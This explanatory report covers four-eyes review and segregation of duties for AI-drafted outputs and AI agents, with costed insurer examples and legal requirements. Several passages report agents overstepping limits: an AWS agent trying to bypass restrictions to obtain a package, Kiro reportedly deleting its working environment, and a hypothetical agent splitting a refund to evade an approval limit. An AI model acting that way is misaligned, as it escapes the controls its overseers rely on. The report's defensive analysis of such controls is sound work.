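# Four-eyes review and segregation of duties for AI outputs in organisations

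## What four-eyes review and segregation of duties are, and what AI outputs get wrong

Organisations use two related controls to stop one person's mistake or fraud from taking effect. Under four-eyes review, nobody may use an output until a second person has checked and approved it. Under segregation of duties, the organisation divides a task so that no one person or system can make, approve and release the same output. Banks, charities and government offices have long applied both to payments and accounts. Many organisations now apply them to the letters, reports, code and decisions that AI systems draft.

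Everyone involved has one of three roles. The maker produces the output. When an AI system drafts the output, the maker is the system together with the person who prompts it. The checker is the person or system that inspects the output and can reject it; someone who may only comment is not a checker. The releaser sends, publishes, files, pays or deploys what the checker has approved. An employee who prompts a model and then reads the draft carefully has done something useful but is still part of the maker, so no second person has checked the draft yet.

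### One payment, two controls

Suppose a company pays an invoice only when two people, Anna and Ben, have approved it. Anna also keeps the list of suppliers the company may pay and their bank accounts. She adds a fake supplier with her own account number, submits an invoice in its name, and approves it. Ben checks that the name and account number match the list, and approves the invoice too. The company then pays Anna, even though it has followed its four-eyes rule.

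Ben compared the invoice with a record that Anna had written, so a more careful comparison would have given the same result. The company lacked segregation of duties. Somebody who neither approves invoices nor releases money should keep the supplier list. Accounting Terms Lexicon's *Segregation of Duties* lists this split as a way to reduce the risk of fake suppliers.

Conversely, an organisation can segregate duties without having anyone check the work. One clerk keeps the supplier list, a manager approves the purchase, an accountant records it and the treasury sends the money, so no one person controls the whole payment. But if the accountant enters €7,300 for an invoice of €3,700 and nobody compares the two afterwards, the organisation pays the wrong sum even though four people were involved.

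*Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) rulebook for federal agencies, revised in 2025, lists the two controls separately. Approval by several levels or units is a form of authorisation, which managers may require for riskier transactions. Segregation of duties means giving different people the work of authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the assets. GAO acknowledges that employees can defeat this separation by acting together.

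Bank supervisors use the words more loosely. In the Basel Core Principles, supervisory standards published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), "four-eyes principle" is an umbrella term for segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* is closer to the ordinary meaning. Its example is a credit decision that a second, independent person must review and sign, and it keeps "dual control" for a stricter rule that requires two people to be present at the same time. "Four-eyes" in a company policy could therefore mean any of these controls, so readers should check which one the policy requires. A firm that collects two signatures may believe it has all these controls while Anna is still in charge of the supplier list.

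### Where the controls come from

Division of duties is much older than modern accounting. Anderson (1976), in *Discussant's Response to An Auditing Perspective of the Historical Development*, mentions it among the Pharaoh's scribes and describes an elaborate Roman version. The Senate controlled revenue and spending, the censors ordered payments, and officials called quaestors handled the money. The censors contracted out tax collection in the presence of the quaestors, which comes close to a four-eyes rule. The English Exchequer, which historians usually date to about 1100, kept three independent records and compared them at the end of each year. Most of these early controls protected the money of rulers and governments, and businesses adopted them later.

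By the twentieth century, accountants were writing down that these controls were for more than preventing theft. *Internal control* (Hay, 1993) recounts that in 1936 the American Institute of Accountants defined "internal check and control" as the measures a company uses to safeguard its cash and other assets and to check the clerical side of its bookkeeping. Banking supervisors now expect something similar under the BIS principles, which require banks to separate the functions of committing the bank, paying away its funds and accounting for its assets and liabilities.

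The military two-person rule likewise guards against both mistakes and sabotage. The U.S. Air Force (2020) instruction on nuclear weapons safety aims to minimise and detect any chance for a lone individual to perform "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The second person must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. For some stored components, the Air Force also divides access by requiring two locks that no individual can open alone. The competence requirement would be demanding if applied to AI drafts, because a colleague who could not recognise a wrong contract clause would not count as the second person.

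Everyday guidance also covers both fraud and honest error. NCVO's *Internal controls*, advice for British charities, recommends two approvals for a payment to guard against either. Its example of an honest error is someone leaving the rent out of the accounts because it is paid by standing order. The University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)* describes the basic idea as ensuring that nobody can both commit and conceal errors or fraud. Concealment matters for honest errors too, because someone who makes an embarrassing mistake and also keeps the records can hide it.

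These documents state what the controls are for, but they do not measure how much a second person catches. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human to an automated decision does not in itself ensure a better outcome. It reserves the word "meaningful" for oversight that improves the decisions, as opposed to a formality.

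### Faults in AI outputs

Five kinds of fault matter for the design of checks, because a checker needs a different method to find each.

- Invented sources: a legal memo cites a court judgment, complete with a date and a case number, that no court ever gave.
- Plausible wrong facts: a market report puts a company's revenue at €41 million when its accounts show €14 million.
- Omissions: a contract summary leaves out the clause that lets the other side cancel at 30 days' notice.
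- Unauthorised actions: an AI agent, a system that carries out steps on its own, has the task of repairing a failing software test and also changes an access setting that nobody asked it to touch.
- Inappropriate content: a reply to one patient contains another patient's diagnosis.

A checker can find the invented source by looking up the judgment, and the wrong revenue figure by comparing it with the accounts. These methods won't catch the clause missing from the contract summary, because every sentence in the summary may be true. To notice the omission, the checker has to read the contract or know what a complete summary would contain. The changed access setting may not appear in the finished code, so the checker also needs to read the record of what the agent did.

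Inappropriate content is material that an organisation must not release even if it is true, such as abusive or discriminatory wording or another person's data. It needs a category apart from error because a check for accuracy can miss it. The diagnosis in the patient's letter, for example, may be accurate, and comparing it with the medical file would then confirm it.

A material error is one serious enough that nobody should use the output until someone has corrected it. Whether an error is material depends on the context. A wrong house number is trivial in a background note but material in the address on a letter about somebody's health.

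### What differs when the maker is an AI

AI first changes the volume of work to be checked. If a clerk takes half an hour to write a letter and a colleague takes four minutes to check it, the check adds little to the cost. When a model drafts the letter in seconds, the check becomes the slow and expensive part of the process, and managers will look for savings there. Auditors faced a similar problem earlier. They had once tested every transaction, but Hay reports that by about 1950 they recognised this was no longer worth its cost. As businesses grew larger and more complex, auditors came to rely on the companies' internal controls instead.

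A human draft often shows where the writer was unsure, for example through a vague sentence or a gap left for a missing figure. A language model can write a false clause number as fluently as a true one. The checker then loses a cue about where to look, and may mistake good writing for good research.

A language model also has no job or reputation to lose, so checking its work is useful only if the check catches faults. When people do the work, part of the value of a second person is deterrence. GAO notes that controls which make detection and prosecution more likely can discourage fraud before it happens, and a clerk who expects a colleague to read a letter has a reason to take care over it. An employee can still commit fraud by prompting a model to favour a friend's application, and segregation of duties works against that much as it always has.

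People also have reason to fear blame. EDPS uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. If an organisation appoints a checker without giving that person the time or the authority to reject anything, the checker mostly serves to take the blame.

The last difference is that one model working from one prompt can repeat the same mistake wherever it applies, whereas ten clerks would make different mistakes. If the prompt contains last year's fee, every letter that quotes the fee is wrong. A checker who spots the error once can have all the affected letters pulled within minutes, but one who believes last year's fee is still in force will approve them all, and the approvals will look like evidence that the letters are correct.

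### Biased checkers and automated ones

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to notice only what it flags. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows the system's incorrect guidance. In one of its examples, which involved no AI, a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people accepted its figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong. A checker who trusts a fluent draft over the file makes the same mistake on a small scale.

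Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when others share responsibility for the task. Anna may skim the invoice because Ben will check it after her, and Ben may skim it because Anna has already signed it. Social loafing is distinct from automation bias, and two human checkers can be prone to both at once.

Software can do some of the checking. An automated filter uses rules or a trained classifier (a program that has learned from examples to sort content into categories) to block or flag content without a person deciding each case. A simple filter might hold back any letter that contains a customer number other than the recipient's. An AI reviewer is a language model asked to find errors in an output, usually another model's. It can compare a letter with a file and explain what seems wrong. Either can act as a checker in a process with segregated duties, but neither is a second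 person, so a draft that only software has approved has not had four-eyes review.

### An invented insurer

This example uses an invented insurer whose AI drafts 1,000 claim letters a week. The figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Starting figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Letters the AI drafts each week | 1,000 |
| Letters with a material factual error | 50 |
| Other letters with inappropriate content | 5 |
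| Time for one check of one letter | 4 minutes |
| Cost of one check | €3 |
| Share of the factual errors that a checker working alone catches | 70% |

Checking every letter once takes nearly 67 hours and costs €3,000 a week. The checker catches 35 of the 50 factual errors and misses 15. The miss rate, the share of faulty outputs that a check lets through, is therefore 30% for these errors. Each error caught costs about €86. Most of that money goes on reading the 945 letters out of 1,000 that have nothing wrong with them. Inappropriate content appears in one letter in 200, and the 70% catch rate for factual errors does not apply to it.

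The 70% is an average, and the share caught in any particular week can be far from it when errors repeat. If the 50 errors are unrelated, the checker will probably catch about 35. If all 50 letters quote the same outdated deductible, the checker may catch all of them or none, depending on whether they know the current figure.

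## Deciding which AI outputs need a second check

The example assumes that the insurer's checker catches 70% of the factual errors. In one test, people who checked AI-drafted messages did much worse. Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulated exercise in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the replies contained serious errors. For each of these, at least 65% of the doctors missed the error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty replies unedited. Only one doctor caught all four.

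One reply misspelt a drug name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. In the other two, the AI missed an emergency. One patient had signs of a possible blood clot. The other was a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed this omission.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error in the AI's drafts, but at most 45% sent the faulty draft unedited, so at least one in five edited it and still left the error in. An organisation therefore can't treat edits as proof that a checker has found the faults. Asking the checkers wouldn't have helped either, because 90% of the doctors trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

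Twenty doctors and four errors are too few to establish a general miss rate, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. But ordinary work could also be harder than the exercise. The researchers suspect that the doctors paid less attention because most of the drafts were sound, even though more than one in five was faulty. At the invented insurer, only about one letter in 18 is faulty, so a checker would go longer without finding anything. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, describes a Dartmouth University analysis of 146,000 real conversations between patients and doctors. The AI drafts often relied on irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, which doctors had to catch before sending.

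These results are a reason to doubt a single check. They don't show how much a second one would add.

### What the second check costs

At the insurer, the first check leaves 15 of the 50 factual errors. A second check of all 1,000 letters takes another 67 hours and costs another €3,000. If it catches 70% of the 15, it finds 10.5 errors a week on average, at about €286 each, compared with €86 each in the first check. Each error costs more to find because only about one letter in 67 now contains an error, compared with one in 20 before the first check.

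A manager who looks only at the total can miss this. Together, the two checks cost €6,000 and catch 45.5 errors, or €132 per error, which is less than half of what the second check costs for each error it catches.

The general formula is short. Let *k* be the cost of one check, *p* the share of outputs that still contain a material error, and *c* the share of those errors that the second checker catches. Then

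cost per error caught = *k* / (*p* × *c*)

For the insurer this is €3 / (0.015 × 0.7), or about €286, so the second check pays for itself if an average error would do more harm than that. If a better model halves the number of errors, this threshold doubles to €571. The threshold will also be higher if both people tend to miss the same errors, because the second checker will then find fewer than 10.5.

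The second check can cost less per error found because the first check is poor and leaves more errors to find. Suppose each of the insurer's checkers catches only 35% of the errors they see, the most that the doctors' results would allow for any one error. The first check then leaves 32.5 errors, and the second finds about 11.4 of them at €264 each. That is slightly cheaper than before, but 21 faulty letters still go out every week, compared with 4.5 when both checkers catch 70%.

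The insurer could also spend the second €3,000 on giving the first checker eight minutes per letter. That person would have to catch 91% of the errors to match two checkers at 70% each. It is uncertain whether the extra time would be enough, but a trial would be cheap and makes sense before hiring a second team.

### When an error is worth the price

Whether €286 is worth paying depends mainly on how severe the harm would be if the error went out, whether anyone could reverse it, how many people it would affect, and whether anyone would notice.

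To assess severity, organisations can borrow a list from *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commission's Office (ICO). The list helps organisations judge whether a decision has a significant effect on someone. It includes effects on a person's finances, such as being denied insurance, and on their job, health, education, housing and reputation. A letter refusing a claim after a house fire clearly has such an effect, but a letter confirming that the insurer has received some photographs probably does not.

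The same decision can be trivial for one person and serious for another. A payment that arrives €200 short may annoy one customer and leave another unable to pay the rent. For automated decisions, the ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently separate the people who would be significantly affected from those who would not. An insurer that knows nothing about its customers' finances could follow the same advice when deciding which payment letters are high-risk.

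Reversibility can matter more than the sum involved. The insurer can make up an underpayment the following week, but it can't undo the disclosure of one customer's diagnosis to another person, and a customer who misses a legal deadline because the letter gave the wrong date may lose the claim for good. With AI agents, reversibility should be considered for each action. A person can discard an email that an agent has drafted, but nobody can reliably recall it once the agent has sent it. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects approval thresholds for agents to be proportionate to the risk of what the agents can do with personal data.

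The number of people an error affects often depends on where it occurs. A wrong sentence in a standard paragraph reaches everyone who receives it, whereas a wrong amount in one letter harms only one customer. Two people should therefore check the paragraph, or the prompt that produces it, before anyone uses it. At the insurer's rates, this check costs €6 and could prevent the same error in hundreds of letters.

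Finally, some errors come to light without a second checker. A customer who receives €500 too little may well complain, but one who receives €500 too much may keep quiet. A customer who is wrongly told that the policy excludes water damage may believe it.

Whether a second check is worthwhile can depend on how likely customers are to complain about an error. Suppose an error costs €1,000 if nobody notices it and €50 to correct if the customer complains in time. If 80% of customers complain, the average error costs €240, so a second check at €286 per error isn't worth it. If only half complain, the average rises to €525 and the check is worth its cost.

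This calculation suits errors that money can repair, but it is a bad way to decide about a letter that might disclose someone's illness or delay urgent treatment. The risk of severe and irreversible harm is reason enough to give such a letter a second check, even if only one person would be harmed.

### Every output, a sample or the exceptions

Checking every letter a second time is the simplest rule to explain and to audit, since any letter without two approvals is a breach. It also takes the most staff time, and the second checker spends most of the day on harmless letters that a colleague has already approved.

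Checking a random sample costs less because it covers fewer letters. If the second checker reads 100 letters picked at random, the work costs €300 and the sample contains 1.5 of the remaining errors on average. The checker catches about one of them. The price is still €286 per error caught, and nearly 14 errors go out. Sampling is more useful for estimating how many errors the first checker misses than for stopping them.

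Under exceptions-only checking, the second checker sees only flagged outputs, so how well it works depends on how outputs are flagged. If software compares each letter with the claims system and flags every amount that differs, the second checker will see many letters that are wrong. If the first checker has to flag letters that seem doubtful, the second will see few of the errors that matter, because the first checker did not doubt the letters that contained them.

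Under risk-based selection, a letter gets a second check if an error in it would do serious harm, even if nothing in it looks wrong. Suppose 200 of the insurer's letters refuse a claim or settle a large one, and that they hold 9 of the 15 remaining errors because they are longer and contain more figures and clauses. Checking only these letters costs €600 and catches 6.3 errors, or about €95 per error caught.

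| Second check of | Cost per week | Errors caught | Cost per error | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No letters | €0 | 0 | n/a | 15 |
| All 1,000 letters | €3,000 | 10.5 | €286 | 4.5 |
| 100 random letters | €300 | 1.05 | €286 | 13.95 |
| 200 high-risk letters with 9 of the 15 errors | €600 | 6.3 | €95 | 8.7 |
| 200 high-risk letters with 3 of the 15 errors | €600 | 2.1 | €286 | 12.9 |

Extending the second check to the other 800 letters would cost another €2,400 and catch 4.2 more errors, or about €571 per error. That is probably too much to spend, given the harm an error in most routine letters would do.

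In the last row of the table, the high-risk letters contain no more than their proportional share of the errors, so the insurer pays €286 per error found, the same as for checking every letter. Selecting by risk can still be worthwhile because a wrong refusal does more damage than a wrong acknowledgement, but the insurer would find errors that are more serious, not a greater number of errors for the same money. Difficult letters may also take longer to check. If each check takes eight minutes and costs €6, the cost per error found in the favourable case rises from €95 to €190.

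These sums don't include the five letters with inappropriate content. Another customer's medical details can turn up in a routine acknowledgement as easily as in a large settlement, so a letter containing them could go out with no second check if the rule is based on claim size. The insurer needs a separate way to find such letters.

### Where EU law requires two people

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of high-risk systems in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context of use. For one use, remote biometric identification, the article's fifth paragraph adds an explicit two-person rule.

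The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. One example would be a camera system that picks a wanted person's face out of a crowd. The European Commission gives the less obvious example of software that identifies public figures by face or voice in media archives. *Annex III*, the Act's list of high-risk uses, excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport.

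The European Commission's official text of *Article 14* prohibits the organisation using the system from acting or deciding on the basis of a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Until then, nobody may stop, exclude or report a person because of the match.

*Recital 73*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason for the rule. It allows the two people to come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The operator who ran the search can therefore supply one of the two verifications, despite being part of the maker. An organisation that wants two checkers who had no part in the search has to go further than the Act requires.

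The Act does not define "separately". On an ordinary reading, each person has to examine the match, so having one examine it and the other countersign would not be enough. The article does not expressly require a blind check, in which neither person sees the other's verdict, although that would be the safest way to keep the verifications separate. Under the recital, the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatic system log entries may be enough to record the two verifications. These entries can't prove that both people compared the faces, only that each pressed a button.

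EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where it considers the requirement disproportionate. A police force can't exempt itself because it is short of staff. The exception still lets lawmakers drop the second person in fields where a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The rule does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026. The 43 amending points reproduced from the published law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leave the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but they set a new start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification.

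The Act will cover systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private company that installs a system in 2027 and does not change its design might therefore never come under the two-person rule.

### Where the law requires one meaningful review

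Other rules require a person to take a real part in the decision but don't require a second person. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), EU data protection authorities decided in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". If a person approves every score without thinking, the decision still falls under Article 22, and adding a second person who does the same presumably wouldn't change that.

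The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The new rules allow significant automated decisions more freely, subject to safeguards, but keep tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards apply when a decision has no meaningful human involvement, so organisations need to know what counts as meaningful.

ICO's draft guidance describes review by one person, who should have the authority to alter the decision, understand the system's limits and risks, and take the relevant data into account. The review has to happen before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still influence it, and the organisation should keep a record of the review. In ICO's example, one manager is enough to look at the data from a clocking-in system and then decide whether to warn an employee about lateness.

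But the ICO expects human review of every decision, so spot checks are insufficient. If the invented insurer operated in the UK and used its AI to decide claims as well as draft the letters, it could not review a tenth of the refusals and count them all as human decisions. Once one person had properly reviewed each refusal, however, the draft guidance would let the insurer choose which ones got a second check.

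These criteria are not yet final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a draft for consultation that will inform a statutory code of practice. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed ICO guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

Many organisations may not carry out even one meaningful review. The legal publisher Chambers reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO found that many employers using it were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. Such employers would gain little from requiring a second check until they had a proper first one.

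In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations of drivers' accounts. The French regulator, CNIL, which cooperated on the case, writes in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. Uber disputes the decision and plans to appeal. A spokesperson said the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Under the ICO's draft, a review done only after a driver had lost access to the account would come too late to count.

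A check can meet the legal standard and still catch few errors. The doctors who tested the patient messages were qualified, could change any draft and saw each one before it went out, which is much of what the ICO looks for in a human reviewer. Most of them still missed the child's ketoacidosis. An organisation that has satisfied the law with one reviewer therefore has to find out how many errors that person misses before deciding where to add a second.

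## Assigning who makes, who checks and who releases

A second check is of little use if the maker can approve the output or send it without approval. Job descriptions are a poor guide to who can do this, since they record only who is supposed to do each task. For example, the invented insurer may tell its staff that only checkers approve letters, while its software gives every claims handler an "approve" button.

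### Mapping the roles

The insurer can find such gaps on paper before it changes any software:

1. List every action that shapes a letter or lets it out, from writing the prompt to sending.
2. Next to each action, write down every person and system able to perform it, going by the permissions in the software.
3. Take each of them in turn and ask whether that person or system could get a faulty letter to a customer without anyone else's agreement.
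4. If so, take away one of the permissions that make it possible or, where that is impractical, add a check by somebody else.

Actions that happen a few times a year but affect every letter are easier to overlook than prompting the model or editing, approving and sending the draft. BDO's *Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, an accounting firm's advice to internal auditors, warns that the power to change approval paths or tolerance settings, or to build bots, can create the same weakness as a conflict in someone's ordinary access.

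Whoever edits the standard prompt is part of the maker for all 1,000 letters a week, and should not check any of them.

Source data needs at least as much care. A claims handler who can alter the claim record can make a false letter match it, as Anna did with her supplier list. An employee who spends the day clearing false alarms has good reason to loosen the filter, so someone else should control its settings. A second person should approve changes to source data and filter settings before they take effect, just as with changes to the prompt.

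Small organisations can't separate every duty. BDO accepts this and lists compensating checks, including independent review, supervisory approval and reconciliation (comparing two sets of records that should agree). Suppose only one person at the insurer knows how to edit the prompt, and she also checks letters. A manager could receive a copy of every prompt change and read it the next morning. About 200 letters may have gone out by then, so this check is good enough for wording that the insurer can correct later, but not for anything irreversible.

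In theory, very few people are needed. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, study decisions made in steps by several parties. They ask when, for any harmful outcome, at least *k* of the parties could each have prevented it at some point, whatever the others did next. They prove that if any division of the steps achieves this, some division among just *k* parties does too, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding one.

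In one example, six factories take turns dumping waste into three lakes. Each factory can reach two of the lakes, and the fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. If the factories are suitably split between two parties, three each, either party can keep all the fish alive by putting one load in each lake, because no lake can then receive more than three.

So the insurer doesn't need a third or fourth signature to give two people the power to stop a letter. But the proof only shows that they have that power. Anna's payment to herself would pass the test, because Ben could have refused it if he had known about it.

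### Giving an AI agent its own account

Once an AI agent can log in to business systems and act in them, the insurer has to list the agent's permissions separately, as it would for a new employee.

The easiest way to connect an agent is to let it use an employee's login, but the agent then inherits all of that employee's permissions. Suppose Maria, a claims handler at the insurer, may both prepare and approve refunds. An agent running under her account can do both as well, and the log will attribute both actions to her. If the software only counts approvals, the agent can prepare a refund and approve it as Maria without independent review.

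KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) suggests asking whether each agent has its own user ID or runs under a shared service account, which several programs use at once. It warns that shared accounts can weaken the audit trail. It also recommends least-privilege access, which gives an agent only the permissions its task requires.

Giving an agent its own account can create a false separation of duties. Suppose Maria asks the agent to prepare a refund, the agent does so under its account, and Maria approves it under hers. The software accepts the approval because the accounts differ, but Maria prompted the agent, so she is partly the maker. The system therefore has to record who instructed the agent and reject that person's approval.

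The software also has to enforce the limits, since an agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* recounts an experiment that Neha Rungta of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, described in December 2026. An agent working on a software build tried to bypass restrictions to obtain a package. An agent that can approve refunds but is told never to do so could fail in a similar way.

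At the same conference, AWS presented Greenlight, software that checks every action an agent takes against company rules, according to The Standard's *Amazon bets on trust to get businesses using AI agents*. The insurer could use software like this to block any refund larger than the premium the customer paid. Someone still has to write that rule, and the permission to change it belongs on the list with prompts and filter settings.

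### A customer refund

Suppose a customer of the fictional insurer pays a €240 premium twice, and a claims handler asks an agent to prepare the refund. The table compares the permissions on the day the insurer connected the agent with those it chose after mapping the roles.

| Action | Who could do it at first | Who can do it after the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Read the policy and payment history | Agent, handler, checker | Agent, handler, checker |
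| Change the customer's bank details | Agent, handler | Customer records team |
| Prepare a refund | Agent, handler | Agent, handler |
| Approve a refund | Handler, checker | Checker |
| Pay a refund | Agent, with or without approval | Payment system, approved refunds only |
| Change the agent's prompt | Handler | Administrator, with a second person's approval |
| Change the amount below which a refund needs no approval | Checker | Finance manager |
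| Compare refunds paid with premiums received | Nobody | Accountant |

Under the first arrangement, the handler could put her own account number in the customer's record, have the agent prepare the refund, approve it and let the agent pay. Even without dishonesty, the agent could misread the amount as €420 and pay it without approval.

After the mapping, the handler and the agent can still prepare a false refund together, but the checker must approve it, and the money goes to an account that neither the handler nor the agent can change. If the checker approves a refund for a customer who never overpaid, the accountant may notice that no second premium came in.

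Repeating the third step of the mapping on the new arrangement is worthwhile, because a clerk in the records team can now enter her own bank account in a customer's record and wait for a genuine refund, which everyone else will handle correctly. Giving the permission to someone else would only move the problem, so this gap needs a compensating check. If the bank details changed recently, the checker could confirm them with the customer, using a phone number that was on file before the change.

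An agent can also get around the approval limit. If refunds under €100 need no approval, an agent told to clear a backlog might pay the €240 as three refunds of €80. KPMG warns that agents may exploit loopholes because they put finishing the task first. The insurer can prevent such splitting by applying the limit to the total refunded to a customer over, say, a month.

A checker who corrects a refund from €420 to €240 has made the new figure, so someone else has to check it. It is usually simpler to reject the refund with a reason and let the handler prepare it again.

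### When a chain of agents breaks the separation

In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) of the accounting firm PwC describe a technology company with agents in four systems. They do not name the company, so it may be a hypothetical example. When a deal closed, the agent in the sales system handed over to one that recorded the revenue in the accounts. A third agent bought the outside services needed to fulfil the contract, and a fourth updated the sales staff's commission.

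No agent had conflicting permissions, and every access review passed. But no person looked at a whole transaction, from the sale to the commission. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission was larger than the company's margin on the deal after the cost of the outside services.

Refunds could go wrong in the same way. The insurer might have one agent update customer records from incoming emails, another prepare refunds and a third approve small ones, each in its own system with its own account. A fraudster could then use an email to change the bank details, request a refund and get it approved and paid, even though no agent could have done more than one of these.

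For the mapping, it therefore makes sense to count everything that one request can set off without a person's approval as a single party. The remedy is to put a person in the chain at a point where they can see the whole transaction. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend a shared identifier that follows a transaction through all the systems. They also recommend that companies manage the software that passes work between agents as strictly as any system that matters to the accounts. KPMG shares the concern about joining separate roles into one automated process, and adds that agents running on one model can share its flaws.

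Agents that come with purchased software are harder to map. A company often relies on a SOC 1 report, in which an auditor examines the supplier's controls that affect its customers' financial statements. KPMG cautions that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover all the risks from agents, and that the customer may be unable to see or change some settings.

An organisation has less control over an agent that belongs to another organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations share rules or have no common authority. An organisation can change every agent's permissions only if it governs all the agents. The insurer can't remove a permission from a car repair shop's agent, but it can block payment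 of that agent's invoices until one of its own staff has checked them.

KPMG, PwC and BDO all sell advice on controls, and none of these publications measures how common such failures are. But their main recommendation is modest. GAO already expects duties to be separated between people, and the firms want companies to extend that separation to agents and across systems.

### What happened at Amazon

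In December 2025 an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Two months later the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused the outage by deleting and recreating the environment it was working in. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

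Amazon blamed the outage on user error and a misconfigured role, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting. Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for access to live production systems. Even on Amazon's account, one engineer's permissions were enough to disrupt a live service with no second person involved.

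Amazon's online shop then had more serious trouble. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026, including six hours in which shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. The Financial Times obtained an internal briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" partly to AI-assisted changes. It also reported a new rule, described in *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

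Amazon says there is no such rule. By its account, only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems allowed the mistake to have a broader impact than it should have.

The internal documents point to a larger role for AI. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document for the meeting about the outages, and Roytburg notes that the later version no longer included the reference to AI-assisted changes. In another document, obtained by CNBC, senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. These documents are not enough to prove the sign-off rule, though Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*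 presents it as fact.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, also reports a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. This is compatible with Amazon's denial, since the reported rule applied to everyone who changed a critical system, not specifically to engineers who used AI.

The broader rule is also better suited to the one incident that Amazon does connect with AI, in which a person made a mistake after reading an AI tool's advice. A rule about AI-written code would not have covered it, and a rule about AI-assisted changes works only if engineers mention where they got their ideas. Requiring two reviews for certain systems applies whether or not AI was involved. However, it would not update the wiki, which was source data that somebody should have been responsible for keeping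 current.

The main objection to the reported sign-off rule was that Amazon no longer had enough people for it. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* argues that it would add to the work of a staff reduced by more than 30,000 layoffs since October 2025. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* predicts that senior engineers will spend less time building and more time reviewing. Other companies have the same difficulty. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that engineering directors began saying around January 2026 that the bottleneck was moving from writing code to reviewing it.

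This can happen quickly. In an invented example, six junior engineers each make five changes a week, and two senior engineers split the reviews equally. Each review takes 20 minutes, so each senior engineer spends five hours a week on reviews. If AI triples the number of changes, that becomes 15 hours, and if one of the two then leaves, the other has to spend 30.

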